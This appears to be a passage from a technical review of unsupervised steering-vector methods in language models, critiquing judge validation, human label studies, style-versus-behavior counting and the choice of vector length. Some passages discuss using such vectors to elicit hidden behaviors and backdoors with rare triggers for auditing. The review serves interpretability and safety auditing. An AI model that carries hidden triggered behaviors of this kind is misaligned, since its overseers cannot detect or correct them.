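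GPT-5.4 described each candidate based on the replies to ten instructions. A smaller model then scored the replies to 128 other instructions from 0 to 2 for how well they fit the description. From the candidates that averaged above 1 and were relevant to the dataset, several judges voted for a set of distinct concepts. Of the 128 candidates, 36 (28%) survived. When the researchers replaced the 16 directions in each setting with 16 randomly chosen difference vectors, only 13 of 128 (10%) survived.

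Each of these random vectors was the difference between activations on two real pieces of text, so some may have passed correctly. The 10% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the pipeline's false-positive rate. The filter also removed near-duplicates and vectors unrelated to the dataset, so the 28% isn't simply the share of vectors that were nameable. A repeat with a different random seed produced 43 survivors, or 34%, so a single run leaves considerable uncertainty.

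The control also shows how filtering can make a method look better than it is. Hiramatsu and colleagues compared the random vectors that passed the filter with the standard steering vector, the average of one set minus the average of the other. The random vectors had more consistent effects in five of the seven settings where any passed, which is unsurprising because the filter selects for consistency. The quality of the vectors that pass is therefore weak evidence that the search was good. The number that pass, compared with a control, is more informative.

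In one setting, increasing the number of candidate directions from 16 to 128 raised the number that survived filtering from 7 to 33, but lowered their share from 44% to 26%. Some of the new vectors had more specific descriptions, such as attacks that overload a website rather than cyberattacks in general.

### Checking the judge

A judge that agrees closely with people about a known behavior may not be good at naming a change that nobody has named before. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 248 of 250 replies, and both disagreements were about whether a refusal was full or partial. But refusals are easy to recognize, and the judge was told what to look for. The 94% agreement in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* also comes from a task where the judge was told the target concept.

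A judge can have high overall accuracy and still make the error that matters most. If 10% of vectors are nameable, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate but misses every nameable one. Researchers therefore need to report *s* and *f* separately.

The instructions to the judge can also affect the result. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that careful wording was essential for reliable concept scores, and includes a revised prompt for the concept "evil". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the judge is told which reply was steered and what the steering was meant to do, then rates from 1 to 100 how well the two match. Knowing this could encourage the judge to find the expected effect. A blind comparison like the one in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* is safer. The judge in that paper also saw ten example pairs on which human reviewers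 had agreed, spread evenly over the possible answers.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* adds two checks that take little effort. The researchers read several hundred scored replies by hand and repeated some of the judging with two other models. Agreement between judges is useful, but the judges may share the same mistakes. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human labels to check their descriptions against and didn't report how often their judges agreed.

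A more direct check would be to add vectors with known effects to the set, such as Mack's Minecraft vector and several that produce planted responses, and count how many get a correct description and pass every step. This would estimate *s*, just as random vectors estimate *f*. The known vectors should include some with subtle effects, or the estimate will be too high.

### Names from sparse-autoencoder features

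A researcher can try to name a steering vector by breaking it into component directions instead of reading the steered text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a steering vector were mostly a sum of two or three labeled features, their labels might serve as its name.

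*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt to do this with MELBO vectors on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The paper first reports success with a supervised vector. Two features were enough to reproduce a refusal direction, and both had labels related to refusal.

The MELBO vectors were harder. The researchers trained them on the question "What is 3940 * 3892?" Some produced step-by-step working, some resembled refusals and some made replies start with a particular character. The researchers took a vector that made replies start with an asterisk, isolated its effect at the target layer and approximated that effect with two features. One was active just before the steps of a calculation, but steering with it had no interesting effect until the text broke down. The other was active where written reasoning about a sum began, and steering with it turned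 other instructions into arithmetic problems.

The second feature gives some indication of the vector's subject, but no one would predict the asterisk from either feature. On Gemma 2B, a combination of 16 features preserved the verbose style and one phrase, though that test used the wrong prompt format. The researchers found no accurate reconstruction of the other MELBO vectors for that model and called their results weak.

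Part of the difficulty is that an SAE learns to describe ordinary activations, and a steering vector isn't one. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains that SAEs use only non-negative amounts of each feature, so they can't directly describe a vector that works by reducing one. It also notes that in earlier work on GPT-2 XL, only some of the features found in steering vectors seemed relevant to the steered behavior, and removing the others sometimes improved the steering.

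A feature's label can also mislead, because it describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what adding the feature does to the output. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the month in dates like "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year often comes next. Steering with their London feature never made the model mention London, even when they made the vector very long. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features, yet steering with those features worked less well than several simpler methods.

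Chalnev and colleagues therefore applied the SAE to the text that steering produces. They generated 896 short continuations with each vector, fed them back through the unsteered model and recorded which features were more active than on ordinary text. For the month feature, these included "last digit of a year" and "the number two", which together describe the output quite well. This method could give a first draft of a name without a judge, and it would work for vectors from any search.

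However, the feature that increased most, over three times as much as the next one, had no clear meaning and was active on 45% of tokens. Someone would have to filter out such common features before the list was useful. The features also describe individual tokens, so they are better suited to detecting a subject like dates than a behavior like agreeing to harmful requests.

Both uses of an SAE are limited to the features it has learned. Mack points out that SAE training does not reward learning a feature that is never active in the training data. A hidden behavior with a rare trigger may well depend on such a feature, so this approach is least likely to provide a name for the behaviors auditors most need to find.

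## Human ratings, and whether a change of style counts

A judge model can approve a description that people would find wrong or useless, so some researchers have asked people. Mallavarapu and Gu report in *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) that 72.8% of the directions they found in Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, matched a control that human annotators had asked for. This is almost six times Mack's 12.5%, but the two figures measure very different things.

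### Two axes from thirty replies

Mallavarapu and Gu don't search for directions with large effects. They look at how a model's replies to a single prompt already differ from one another:

1. Sample 30 replies to the prompt at a fairly high level of randomness (a temperature of 0.9).
2. Record the activations at the second-to-last layer and average them over the tokens of each reply, which gives one vector $h_i$ per reply.
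3. Find the two directions along which these 30 vectors vary most.
4. Write new replies while adding each direction to the activations, then while subtracting it, to get a text from each end of the axis.
5. Show both texts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older chat model, and have it name the main difference in style.

The third step is principal component analysis (PCA). If $\bar h$ is the average of the 30 vectors, the first axis is the solution to

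$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\langle v,\ h_i-\bar h\rangle^2$$

The second axis solves the same problem but has to be orthogonal to the first.

The 20 prompts were all short writing tasks, such as describing a thunderstorm or announcing a project launch to colleagues. With two axes per prompt, each run produced 40 axes. One axis for the project launch got the label "Formality". Text from one end opened with "Hey Team!" and closed with a hashtag, while text from the other opened with "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

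### Matching the labels to requests

Eight annotators listed up to five "magic sliders" they would like for each prompt. They averaged 3.9 per prompt and made 245 different requests in total. A label counted as a match if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a request. The 72.8% is the average share of labels that matched over nine runs with different random seeds.

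Mallavarapu and Gu also report recall, the share of an annotator's requests for a prompt that the two axes matched. Two axes can match at most two requests, so the maximum recall for an annotator with *n* requests is min(2, *n*)/*n*, which averages about 51.7%. The reported recall is 43.6%, or 84% of that maximum.

This recall is surprisingly high. Only 72.8% of the axes matched anyone's request, so even if every annotator had asked for every matched control, we would expect recall to reach only about 73% of the maximum. It could be higher if one label matched several requests from the same person, but then 51.7% wouldn't be a true maximum. It could also be higher if the matches were concentrated on prompts with few requests. An appendix tests eleven similarity thresholds, and at each one recall is about 0.55 times the share of matching labels, which would be an odd coincidence if these were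 separate counts. The share of matching labels is therefore safer to rely on.

### What a match is worth

The eight annotators made about 31 requests per prompt, including repeats, and a label had to resemble only one of them. The average number of different requests per prompt must be between 12 and 31. If an irrelevant style word had a 3% chance of resembling any given request, it would match at least one of 12 different requests 31% of the time, and at least one of 31 different requests 61% of the time. Mallavarapu and Gu don't make clear whether a label had to match a request for the same prompt. If a match with any of the 245 requests counted, chance matches would be even more common.

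The pooling also makes it hard to compare the labels with human agreement. Mallavarapu and Gu report 47.2% agreement between annotators but don't define the measure exactly. If it is the chance that one person's request appears on another person's list, and the lists are independent, the request would appear on at least one of seven other lists about 99% of the time. A fairer comparison would score both each annotator's requests and the machine's labels against the other seven annotators' lists.

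The similarity threshold matters a great deal too. The appendix gives these results for a single run:

| Similarity required | Matching labels (of 40) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 19 | 47.5% |
| 0.85 | 14 | 35% |
| 1.00 (same wording) | 10 | 25% |

The share falls steadily, so there is no natural threshold. Mallavarapu and Gu describe 0.65 as a mid-range setting and defend it with pairs like "sarcasm" and "cynicism", which score about 0.68. But a cynical reply needn't be sarcastic, so someone who had heard one word could easily fail to recognize the other.

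This run also scored ten points below the nine-run average, but with only 40 axes, that gap could easily be chance. The Wilson interval for 25 of 40 is about 47% to 76%.

### The missing controls

The study has no random-direction or shuffled-label control in the main text or the appendices. Both would be useful, because the instructions to Llama-3 require exactly one word and don't allow the answer "no difference". If a random direction barely changed a workplace message, Llama-3 would still have to name a style, and "formality" would be a good guess at something an annotator had requested.

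The researchers could run a shuffled control by comparing each label with the requests for an unrelated prompt, or by showing people mismatched labels and texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) includes a control of this kind. When a judge model received texts produced for a different vector, it named that vector's concept 97% of the time on text concepts from AXBENCH, which is good evidence that its answers depended on the texts.

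The closest thing to a control in Mallavarapu and Gu's study is a text-only baseline, which applied PCA to embeddings of the 30 replies instead of the model's activations. Of the resulting labels, 38.4% matched a request, although the axes mostly reflected surface properties such as length and shared vocabulary. A match rate in the high thirties may therefore be possible without finding much about style, which would leave about 34 percentage points attributable to using activations. The comparison is also imperfect because a direction in the embedding space can't steer the model. The baseline labels presumably came from ordinary replies, whereas the main method used steered replies, which may have differed more sharply.

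The result also depends on the model. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the labels matched. Mallavarapu and Gu found that the model's two strongest axes mainly reflected structure and formatting, and suggest that style may appear in weaker axes they didn't extract. Some labels were incoherent, but others described the format. A formatting change such as a switch to bullet points is easy to name, so 35.3% may understate how many axes were nameable.

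Across the nine runs, 82.5% of the 360 axes had a label that reappeared for the same prompt. This measures the stability of the labels but not of the directions. If Llama-3 tends to output "vividness" for any text about a thunderstorm, the label will reappear even if the directions have little in common. Comparing the directions by cosine similarity would help show whether they recur too.

### Do people think the labels fit?

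In the second phase, the same eight annotators saw each label with the texts from the two ends of its axis and rated the fit from 1 to 5. Of the 320 ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5, and the median was 4.

Mallavarapu and Gu compare these ratings with the neutral value of 3 and find a difference far too large to be due to chance. But wrong labels wouldn't necessarily get an average rating of 3. "Enthusiasm" could fit many pairs of texts fairly well, and people who see a label first may look for evidence that it fits. Mixing in some wrong labels would have shown how generous the annotators were.

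Pairs of annotators gave the same rating 57.5% of the time and ratings within one point of each other 90.9% of the time. Most ratings were at the top of the scale, so many pairs would be within a point of each other by chance. If 30% of ratings were 5, 46% were 4, 15% were 3, 6% were 2 and 3% were 1, two annotators who drew their ratings at random from this distribution would agree exactly about a third of the time and be within a point of each other about three-quarters of the time. The annotators did better than that on both measures, so they were responding to something in the texts. The paper also gives a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.844, where 1 is perfect.

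In a stricter test, people would use the names to predict something. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which annotators saw only a word cloud of the concepts behind a model's decision and had to guess whether the model had labeled a film review positive or negative. They often guessed the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. A blind matching test would check the names of steering vectors in a similar way.

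### People who tried the controls

A follow-up, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), turned the axes into sliders in a writing tool and gave it to 16 people. Fourteen agreed at least slightly that the labels described the changes accurately, and the other two were neutral. Participants were less sure that a slider changed *only* what its label described (median 4.5 on a seven-point scale), so a label can be accurate but incomplete.

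All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them. This is compatible with the 72.8%, because a control can match one of eight people's requests without occurring to most of them. The answers also show that using requests as the criterion favors behaviors people can already think of. Mack's Minecraft vector would fail, since hardly anyone would list Minecraft as a control they wanted.

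A smaller test in the same study comes close to the missing control. Eight more people judged 12 labels from the discovered axes and 12 that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI chat model, had proposed for the same four prompts, without knowing which were which. They called the discovered labels useful in 81.3% of judgments and the proposed ones in 84.4%. The figures imply that four of the 12 labels were the same in both sets. A model with no access to the activations can evidently produce labels that people find useful about as often.

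Participants judged the discovered labels useful but unanticipated 29.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the proposed labels. This is some evidence that the axes add something, though Mallavarapu and Gu call the test exploratory. Participants judged only the labels, so we can't tell from this test whether either set described what a slider would do.

### Other unsupervised directions

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports higher rates with a better sampling method. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which activations are unusually non-Gaussian, often because a few contexts produce extreme values. They drew 50 directions at random from each of three small models. Experts labeled 142 of the 150 directions (95%) and were highly confident in 127 (85%).

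A second expert checked those 127 labels by writing prompts that should activate each direction and similar prompts that shouldn't. The expert found 121 labels supported and six partly supported, and often made the wording more precise, for example by changing "gaming language" to "video-game discourse". Because the expert saw the original labels, this is evidence that the labels held up under testing, but not that two people would independently choose the same name.

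Like the labels of SAE features, these describe what activates a direction, not what adding it does. Many are also very narrow. One direction responds to the word "after", which is easy to name, but we can't predict from it what the model would write if the direction were added. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how many steering vectors produce a nameable behavior.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, deal more directly with behavior but report no human ratings. They grouped prompts by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse, then trained a small network to compress the model's activations into two numbers that predict the group. Training encouraged each change between groups to involve only one of the numbers. The researchers named both numbers themselves, using a plot of harmful, harmless and merely harmful-looking prompts. They interpreted one as harmfulness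 and the other as topic, though "topic" is too vague to predict much.

### Why these rates aren't comparable with MELBO's

Unlike MELBO, PCA finds only the main ways in which a model's ordinary replies vary. If a model gives a certain kind of reply 1% of the time, that kind has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 samples. A single such reply would also have to be very different from the rest to determine one of the top two axes. A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prompt would probably never appear.

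The denominators also differ. Mack's 12.5% covers every vector from the run he reported, while Mallavarapu and Gu kept only the two strongest axes for each prompt, out of the up to 29 that thirty replies define. If none of the other 27 matched a request, the share of all 29 that matched would be 5%. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

The tests also differ. Mallavarapu and Gu found, labeled and rated each axis on the same prompt, so they didn't check whether its effect carried over to other prompts. They also told Llama-3 to name a style, not the subject matter. If a direction had made the text about Minecraft, Llama-3 would have had to give it a style label such as "playful".

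### Is a change of style a behavior?

Nearly everything these axes change is style, so their yield could be close to zero for someone who doesn't count style as behavior.

There is a good case for counting a change of style, since a consistent change of tone can pass every test for a nameable behavior. Some evaluations already count style. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), for example, tells its judge models to give full marks for coherence if the steered texts share "the same concepts, themes, style, or structure". A chatbot that becomes cold or flattering may also harm users even if its facts stay the same, and a reader who discards such changes in advance could miss that.

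One argument against counting style changes is that they are easy to produce by accident. Ordinary sampling already makes some replies longer, warmer or more formal than others, and many disturbances probably do the same. If each of these changes counts, a search can reach a high yield without revealing anything an auditor couldn't see by sampling the model a few times. Style words are also imprecise, and one label in the slider study, "Tone", could describe almost any change of style.

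Length makes this worse because it tends to change along with other things. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they didn't control for length or formatting. In their formality example, the formal text has 72 words before it breaks off, and the informal one has 40. "Long-winded" or "grandiose" would describe the formal text about as well as "formal".

A rewriting test could separate the two cases. Someone who doesn't know which replies were steered rewrites all the replies in the same plain tone and format. They cut repetition and padding but keep every claim, instruction, question, warning and refusal, and they don't translate. A second person then reads the description and tries to pick out the steered replies from the rewrites. If they succeed more often than chance on held-out prompts, the description captures a change in what the model does, and the vector counts as producing a behavior.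 If they succeed only with the original wording, the change is stylistic drift.

**Formality** usually fails this test, because "Hey Team!" and "Greetings esteemed colleagues" both become a plain greeting. But in the example, the informal text thanks everyone who contributed, while the formal one includes no thanks. That difference would remain after the rewriting, although a reader couldn't predict it from the word "formality". If the thanks disappeared on other prompts too, the vector would have a behavior, but "leaves out thanks" would be a better name for it.

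A change in **answer length** counts as a behavior or as drift depending on what text the vector adds or removes. If a vector only adds padding, the rewriting removes the difference and the change is drift. Mack's arithmetic vectors also made replies longer, but they added step-by-step working, which would survive the rewriting, so the change counts as a behavior. A vector that shortened medical answers by dropping the warnings would also count.

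**Preachiness** usually passes, because a preachy reply tells the user what they ought to do, and that advice remains when the reply is reworded plainly. If the reply only sounds solemn and contains no moral judgment, the change is drift.

The test is hard to apply when the meaning depends on tone. A sarcastic "great idea" means the opposite of a sincere one, so the person rewriting it has to decide whether the output is sarcastic. Using two rewriters would show how often that decision affects the result.

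Whether a change of style counts can noticeably affect a small count. Of the three vectors that steered cleanly in the 20-adapter study, the ones for follow-up questions and preaching would probably pass the rewriting test. The empathy vector would pass if the model offered actual help or comfort, but not if it only used warmer words. The yield would then be 15% with the empathy vector or 10% without it. Reporting the yield both with and without stylistic drift lets readers use whichever figure suits their purpose.

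## How the size of the added vector changes what can be described

Whether a reader can name a vector's behavior also depends on how long the vector is.

### The middle range

For most examples in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack found an intermediate "Goldilocks" value of R, the size of the added vector, that gave varied but fluent text. With a smaller R, the model repeated or reworded its usual reply, and with a larger R it produced gibberish. He often found such a value for adapters too, but not for random vectors.

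*ARENA4.0 Capstone* has the most detailed measurements of this range for MELBO vectors. The participants put the source and target layers about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varied R, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the steered replies were comprehensible. Average coherence started to fall once R passed 0.55. The replies mixed readable text with nonsense until R reached about 0.9, and were mostly nonsense after that.

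The participants settled on an R of about 0.7, which is in the mixed zone. At that length, some vectors had presumably begun to break the text while others were only starting to have an effect. The best R for a whole set is therefore a compromise, because each vector may have a different middle range.

They also tried to find the best R automatically, using the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the replies produced by different vectors. This score peaked at an R of 0.7 or 0.75 (they give both figures), close to the value they had chosen by eye. They call it a diversity score, although a higher score means the replies are more alike. The score also fell at small values of R, which is odd because nearly every vector should produce the same refusal there, and the similarity should be close to 1.

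Perhaps their graph shows 1 minus the similarity. That would explain the low scores at small R, but the score also stayed around 0.1 from an R of 1 up to 32, so different vectors would have to produce nearly identical nonsense. The participants do suspect that always picking the most probable token made the replies repetitive. Either way, the main reason to trust the peak is that it matches their own impression, and they acknowledge that the method may not work in general.

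### Why short vectors do so little

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) helps explain the middle range. The study moved gradually from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's and measured how the output changed. There were large stable regions in which the output barely changed, separated by fairly sharp boundaries. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

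Different regions seemed to correspond to different meanings. A short steering vector may therefore leave the activation in its original region, so the model gives its usual reply. A longer one may push it into a neighboring region, where the model writes as it would for another kind of prompt. An even longer one may push it far from any activation that ordinary text produces. This account is plausible, but the experiment moved between two real activations, and a steering vector can leave the range of real activations much sooner.

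*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) examines the same flat response, which researchers call an activation plateau. The experiments rotate an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction and measure the effect at the second-to-last layer. Rotation keeps the activation's length fixed, whereas adding a vector usually changes both length and direction. The paper compares directions that represent features with directions that don't, and reports evidence that the model's resistance to disturbances is specific to features. It also cites a 2025 finding by Shinkle and Heimersheim that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. MELBO's source and target layers are far apart, so its objective may be nearly flat until R is large enough to leave the plateau.

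Changes of the same size to a model's activations can have different effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier result by Gurnee, who found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than replacing them with random vectors the same distance from the originals.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that direction also matters for long steering vectors. The vectors it tested make a model perform a simple word task, and they had to be much longer than the natural changes in the model's activations. On a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. The effect was more selective in some models than in others.

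However, the vectors' names didn't quite match their effects. When the researchers kept the task the same but changed which words stood for the answers, the unsteered models followed the new scheme. The steering effect did not reverse to match, and part of it remained tied to the original words. Someone who saw only the original version might say that the vector makes the model do the task, when "favors certain answer words" would be more accurate. Long unsupervised vectors could mislead a reader in the same way, so the held-out prompts should include some where the model's reply would show which of the two descriptions is right.

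### The length used in the search and the length used afterward

A vector's effects can be observed at a different length from the R used to find it. The ARENA participants rescaled their vectors after training, and Mack subtracted vectors 9 and 22 at about ten times their trained length.

On the hardened version of Mistral-7B, he fitted a DCT with an R of 0.21, but adding vectors of that length had no meaningful effect. When he multiplied the length by four, to 0.84, the best vector achieved the 62% success rate. If he had counted nameable vectors at the original length, the yield would have been about zero.

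MELBO searches for the direction with the largest effect at length R, but a different direction might have a larger effect at another length, such as 4R. A report of a yield should therefore state both the length used in the search and the length at which the vectors were applied.

### Does a small R find more meaningful directions?

In a footnote to *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack suggests finding especially important features by using a small R (the size of the added vector) and more computing power to search for different solutions. He expects a larger R to find more varied but less meaningful behaviors. If he is right, researchers could raise the share of nameable vectors by lowering R, though the search would take longer.

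The post didn't test whether R affects how many vectors have a nameable behavior. The ARENA sweep varied R but measured readability and similarity instead. A direct test would train the same number of vectors at several values of R, apply them all at comparable lengths, and have readers count how many have a nameable behavior, without knowing which R produced each vector.

The mathematics does show that the rule can't hold for arbitrarily small R. For very short vectors, the change at the target layer is approximately $J\theta$, where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, MELBO then maximizes

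$$\sum_{i,t} \|J_{i,t}\,\theta\|^2 = \theta^\top \Big(\sum_{i,t} J_{i,t}^\top J_{i,t}\Big)\theta$$

over vectors of length R. Apart from exact ties, this function has only one peak and its mirror image. Gradient ascent would reach one of these two from practically any random start, so restarting the search would find nothing new. The researcher could still get more vectors by requiring them to be orthogonal, but these would be the successive solutions to the linear problem, which are essentially the directions that *Power Steering* finds.

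Those directions did poorly in Mack's linear DCT but well in the tests by Ayyub and Strand. Neither comparison tests the rule directly, because the methods differ in more than R and neither study counted nameable vectors.

### Calibrating R for a deep causal transcoder

Mack's later work on DCTs gives a reason to avoid a very small R. In an exponential DCT, doubling R doubles the weight of the first derivatives in the fit, quadruples that of the second derivatives and multiplies that of the third by eight. The first derivatives therefore dominate when R is small, and they identify the true directions only if those directions are exactly orthogonal. With a large R, the higher derivatives dominate, and Mack expects these to be noisy.

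He also wants some nonlinearity for a more general reason. On one theory, networks store many features in overlapping directions, so each computation needs a nonlinear gate to filter out interference from other features. Meaningful computation would then happen at vector lengths where the response is noticeably nonlinear. If that length is about the same for all important directions, a single R should work both for fitting the DCT and for steering.

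To find this R, he compares the network's true response with a linear prediction:

1. Draw several directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at random, each of length 1.
2. For each one, compute $u_\ell = Jv_\ell$, the change per unit of length that the first derivatives predict.
3. Choose a trial value of R, add $Rv_\ell$ at the source layer, and measure the actual average change at the target layer, $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$.
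4. Subtract the linear prediction $Ru_\ell$ and add up the squared lengths of the errors:

$$E(R) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \big\|\Delta_R(v_\ell) - R\,u_\ell\big\|^2$$

5. Adjust R until E(R) = 0.5.

A case with one direction and one output number shows how this works. Let the true change be $e^{0.1R} - 1$. Its slope at zero is 0.1, so the linear prediction is 0.1R, and the condition is

$$\big(e^{0.1R} - 1 - 0.1R\big)^2 = 0.5$$

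The error inside the brackets must therefore be about 0.707. It is 0.701 at R = 9.9 and 0.718 at R = 10, so the solution is slightly above 9.9. At that length, the true change is about 1.70 and the linear prediction is 0.99, so a substantial part of the response is nonlinear. At R = 1, the true change is 0.105 and the prediction is 0.100, so the response is close to linear.

The example also shows that 0.5 is not a universal constant. Because the formula adds up the errors, using ten identical directions instead of one would lower R from 9.9 to about 6.0. Doubling the size of all the activations at the target layer would lower it to about 7.4 without changing what the network computes. Anyone who reuses 0.5 should therefore also use the same number of random directions and check whether the new model's activations are of similar size.

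Mack found that 0.5 worked on several models with about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, when the source and target layers were ten layers apart. He got similar results with it on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. He calls the calibration procedure preliminary and expects later work to refine or replace it, perhaps by drawing on the ARENA participants' sweep or the research on activation plateaus. The hardened Mistral model shows one limit of the procedure, which gave an R of 0.21 that was too small for steering.

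Calibrating on random directions is another weak point, because a search looks for directions with unusually large effects. If a learned direction were three times as sensitive as the one in the example, its change would be $e^{0.3R} - 1$, or about 18.5 at the calibrated R of 9.9. That is about 11 times the change for the random direction. A real network's response probably levels off before that, but an R that suits random directions could still be too large for some learned ones.

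### Sweeps on other scales

In the 20-adapter study, a scale of 1 means adding the average difference between the adapted and original activations. The researcher reports that all the vectors tested worked over the same range of scales and produced gibberish outside it. The follow-up-question vector outperformed the unsteered model at scale 1, and the model asked more questions as the scale increased. At scale 7, counting question marks became unreliable because the model sometimes rambled through many questions without using a question mark. The empathy and preachiness vectors stopped working beyond scale 4, where the text was so poor that Gemini, in blind ratings, scored the steered replies lower on the trait than the unsteered ones.

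The common window is limited evidence because these three experiments used the three vectors that steered most cleanly. Vectors that needed a different scale may have been among those that had already failed. The scale also multiplies each vector's length, so the same scale adds twice as much for a vector that is twice as long.

Mallavarapu and Gu found that their style axes produced coherent text up to a coefficient of about 0.75; beyond that, it could become repetitive and ungrammatical. They used 0.6 for the texts that people rated. They didn't test whether the style strengthens steadily as the coefficient rises, so it's unclear whether a weaker setting would have led to the same labels.

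Studies of supervised vectors report the same pattern. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found coherent replies for coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4 and gibberish outside that range. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested five strengths on Qwen3.5-27B. Weak steering had little effect, while strong steering caused repeated symbols and nearly empty replies. According to the paper, these results don't establish a best strength for models in general.

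That paper also includes incoherent replies in the denominator when it calculates rates over its 313 prompts, which can change the rates greatly. If a strong vector makes 90 of 100 replies incoherent and 8 of the other 10 show the behavior, the rate is 8% of all replies but 80% of coherent ones.

### Why the numbers can't be compared

The coherent ranges appear to run from 0.4 to 4, but each study defines its number differently.

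| Study | Where coherence fails | What the number multiplies | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARENA4.0 Capstone* | Declines after 0.55, mostly nonsense from about 0.9 | A vector of length 1, so the number is R | One early layer |
| The 20-adapter study | Beyond 4 | An average difference in activations | A separate vector for each layer |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Beyond about 0.75 | An axis of length 1 | Presumably the second-to-last layer |
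| *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* | Beyond 0.4 | A vector for a personality trait | Every layer, at the last token of the prompt |
| *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Examples of nonsense at 3 and 5 | A difference between two averages | Layers 0 to 15 |

Even two studies that both report R may not be comparable, because the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation it changes. A vector of length 0.6 is 10% of an activation of length 6 but only 1% of one of length 60. The post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* reports that activations get longer with depth, at a rate that varies between model families. The same R is therefore a smaller relative change at a later layer, and may be a smaller or larger one in another model.

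Researchers can correct for this by dividing the length of what they add by the typical length of an activation at the same layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\text{added vector}\|}{\text{average of } \|h\| \text{ over ordinary tokens}}$$

Here *h* is the unsteered activation. Reporting ρ takes almost no extra work because the averages come from running the model on ordinary text.

Vectors of the same size can still have different effects. When a vector is added at 16 layers, the effects accumulate because the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the 16 vectors pointed the same way and later layers didn't change them, they would add up to one vector 16 times as long. Adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt presumably has a weaker effect than adding it at every token. Researchers therefore also need to report which layers and tokens they steered.

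### Can one length suit every vector?

The common window in the 20-adapter study suggests that one setting can suit several vectors, but some of the code vectors from Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat worked only when they were much longer than the original. Mack has the impression that Qwen1.5-7B is less sensitive to the choice of R than Mistral-7B. On a more sensitive model, a single R would presumably fall outside the middle range of more vectors, so the yield would look lower even if the model had just as many nameable directions.

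The best length may also vary between prompts, or between tokens in one reply. On Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering with two methods that shift activations in a more controlled way. As the coefficient rose, text from uniform steering became less probable and a judge rated it less coherent. Text from the other two methods degraded less. These vectors were supervised, for honesty and compassion, but limiting how far each activation can move might also help a count of unsupervised vectors miss fewer behaviors.

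A simpler option is to try each vector at several lengths. This should raise the true yield, because at the shared R some vectors are too weak to show their effect and others are so strong that they ruin the text. It wouldn't necessarily find many more behaviors. For example, lengthening hundreds of code vectors until they worked would make hundreds more vectors describable but add only one behavior.

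### Choosing the length after seeing the output

A sweep also gives every useless vector more chances to pass by luck. If a reader or judge model wrongly passes a vector with probability *f* at each length, and the errors at *k* lengths are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

With *f* at 5% and eight lengths, this is 34%. Errors at neighboring lengths are probably related because the replies are similar, so the true figure would be between 5% and 34%.

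The increase in yield also depends on whether the researcher chooses one length for all the vectors or a separate length for each. An example is a search that returns 32 vectors, none with a nameable behavior, with the same error rate as before.

| How the researcher chooses the length | Expected false passes out of 32 | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| One length, fixed in advance | 1.6 | 5% |
| The best of eight lengths for the whole set | 3.5 | 11% |
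| The best of eight lengths for each vector | 10.8 | 34% |

Mack tuned R by hand for a whole set of vectors, so the middle row is closest to what he did. He doesn't say how many values he tried. The ARENA participants chose a scaling factor for each vector, which is closer to the last row. They named at least five vectors out of 128, which is still low, but someone who scaled each vector separately and counted every plausible change could get a much higher yield from the same vectors.

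The same problem arises whenever someone tunes a setting and reports the result on the same data. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, uses "meta-overfitting" for the gap between performance on the tuning data and performance on new data.

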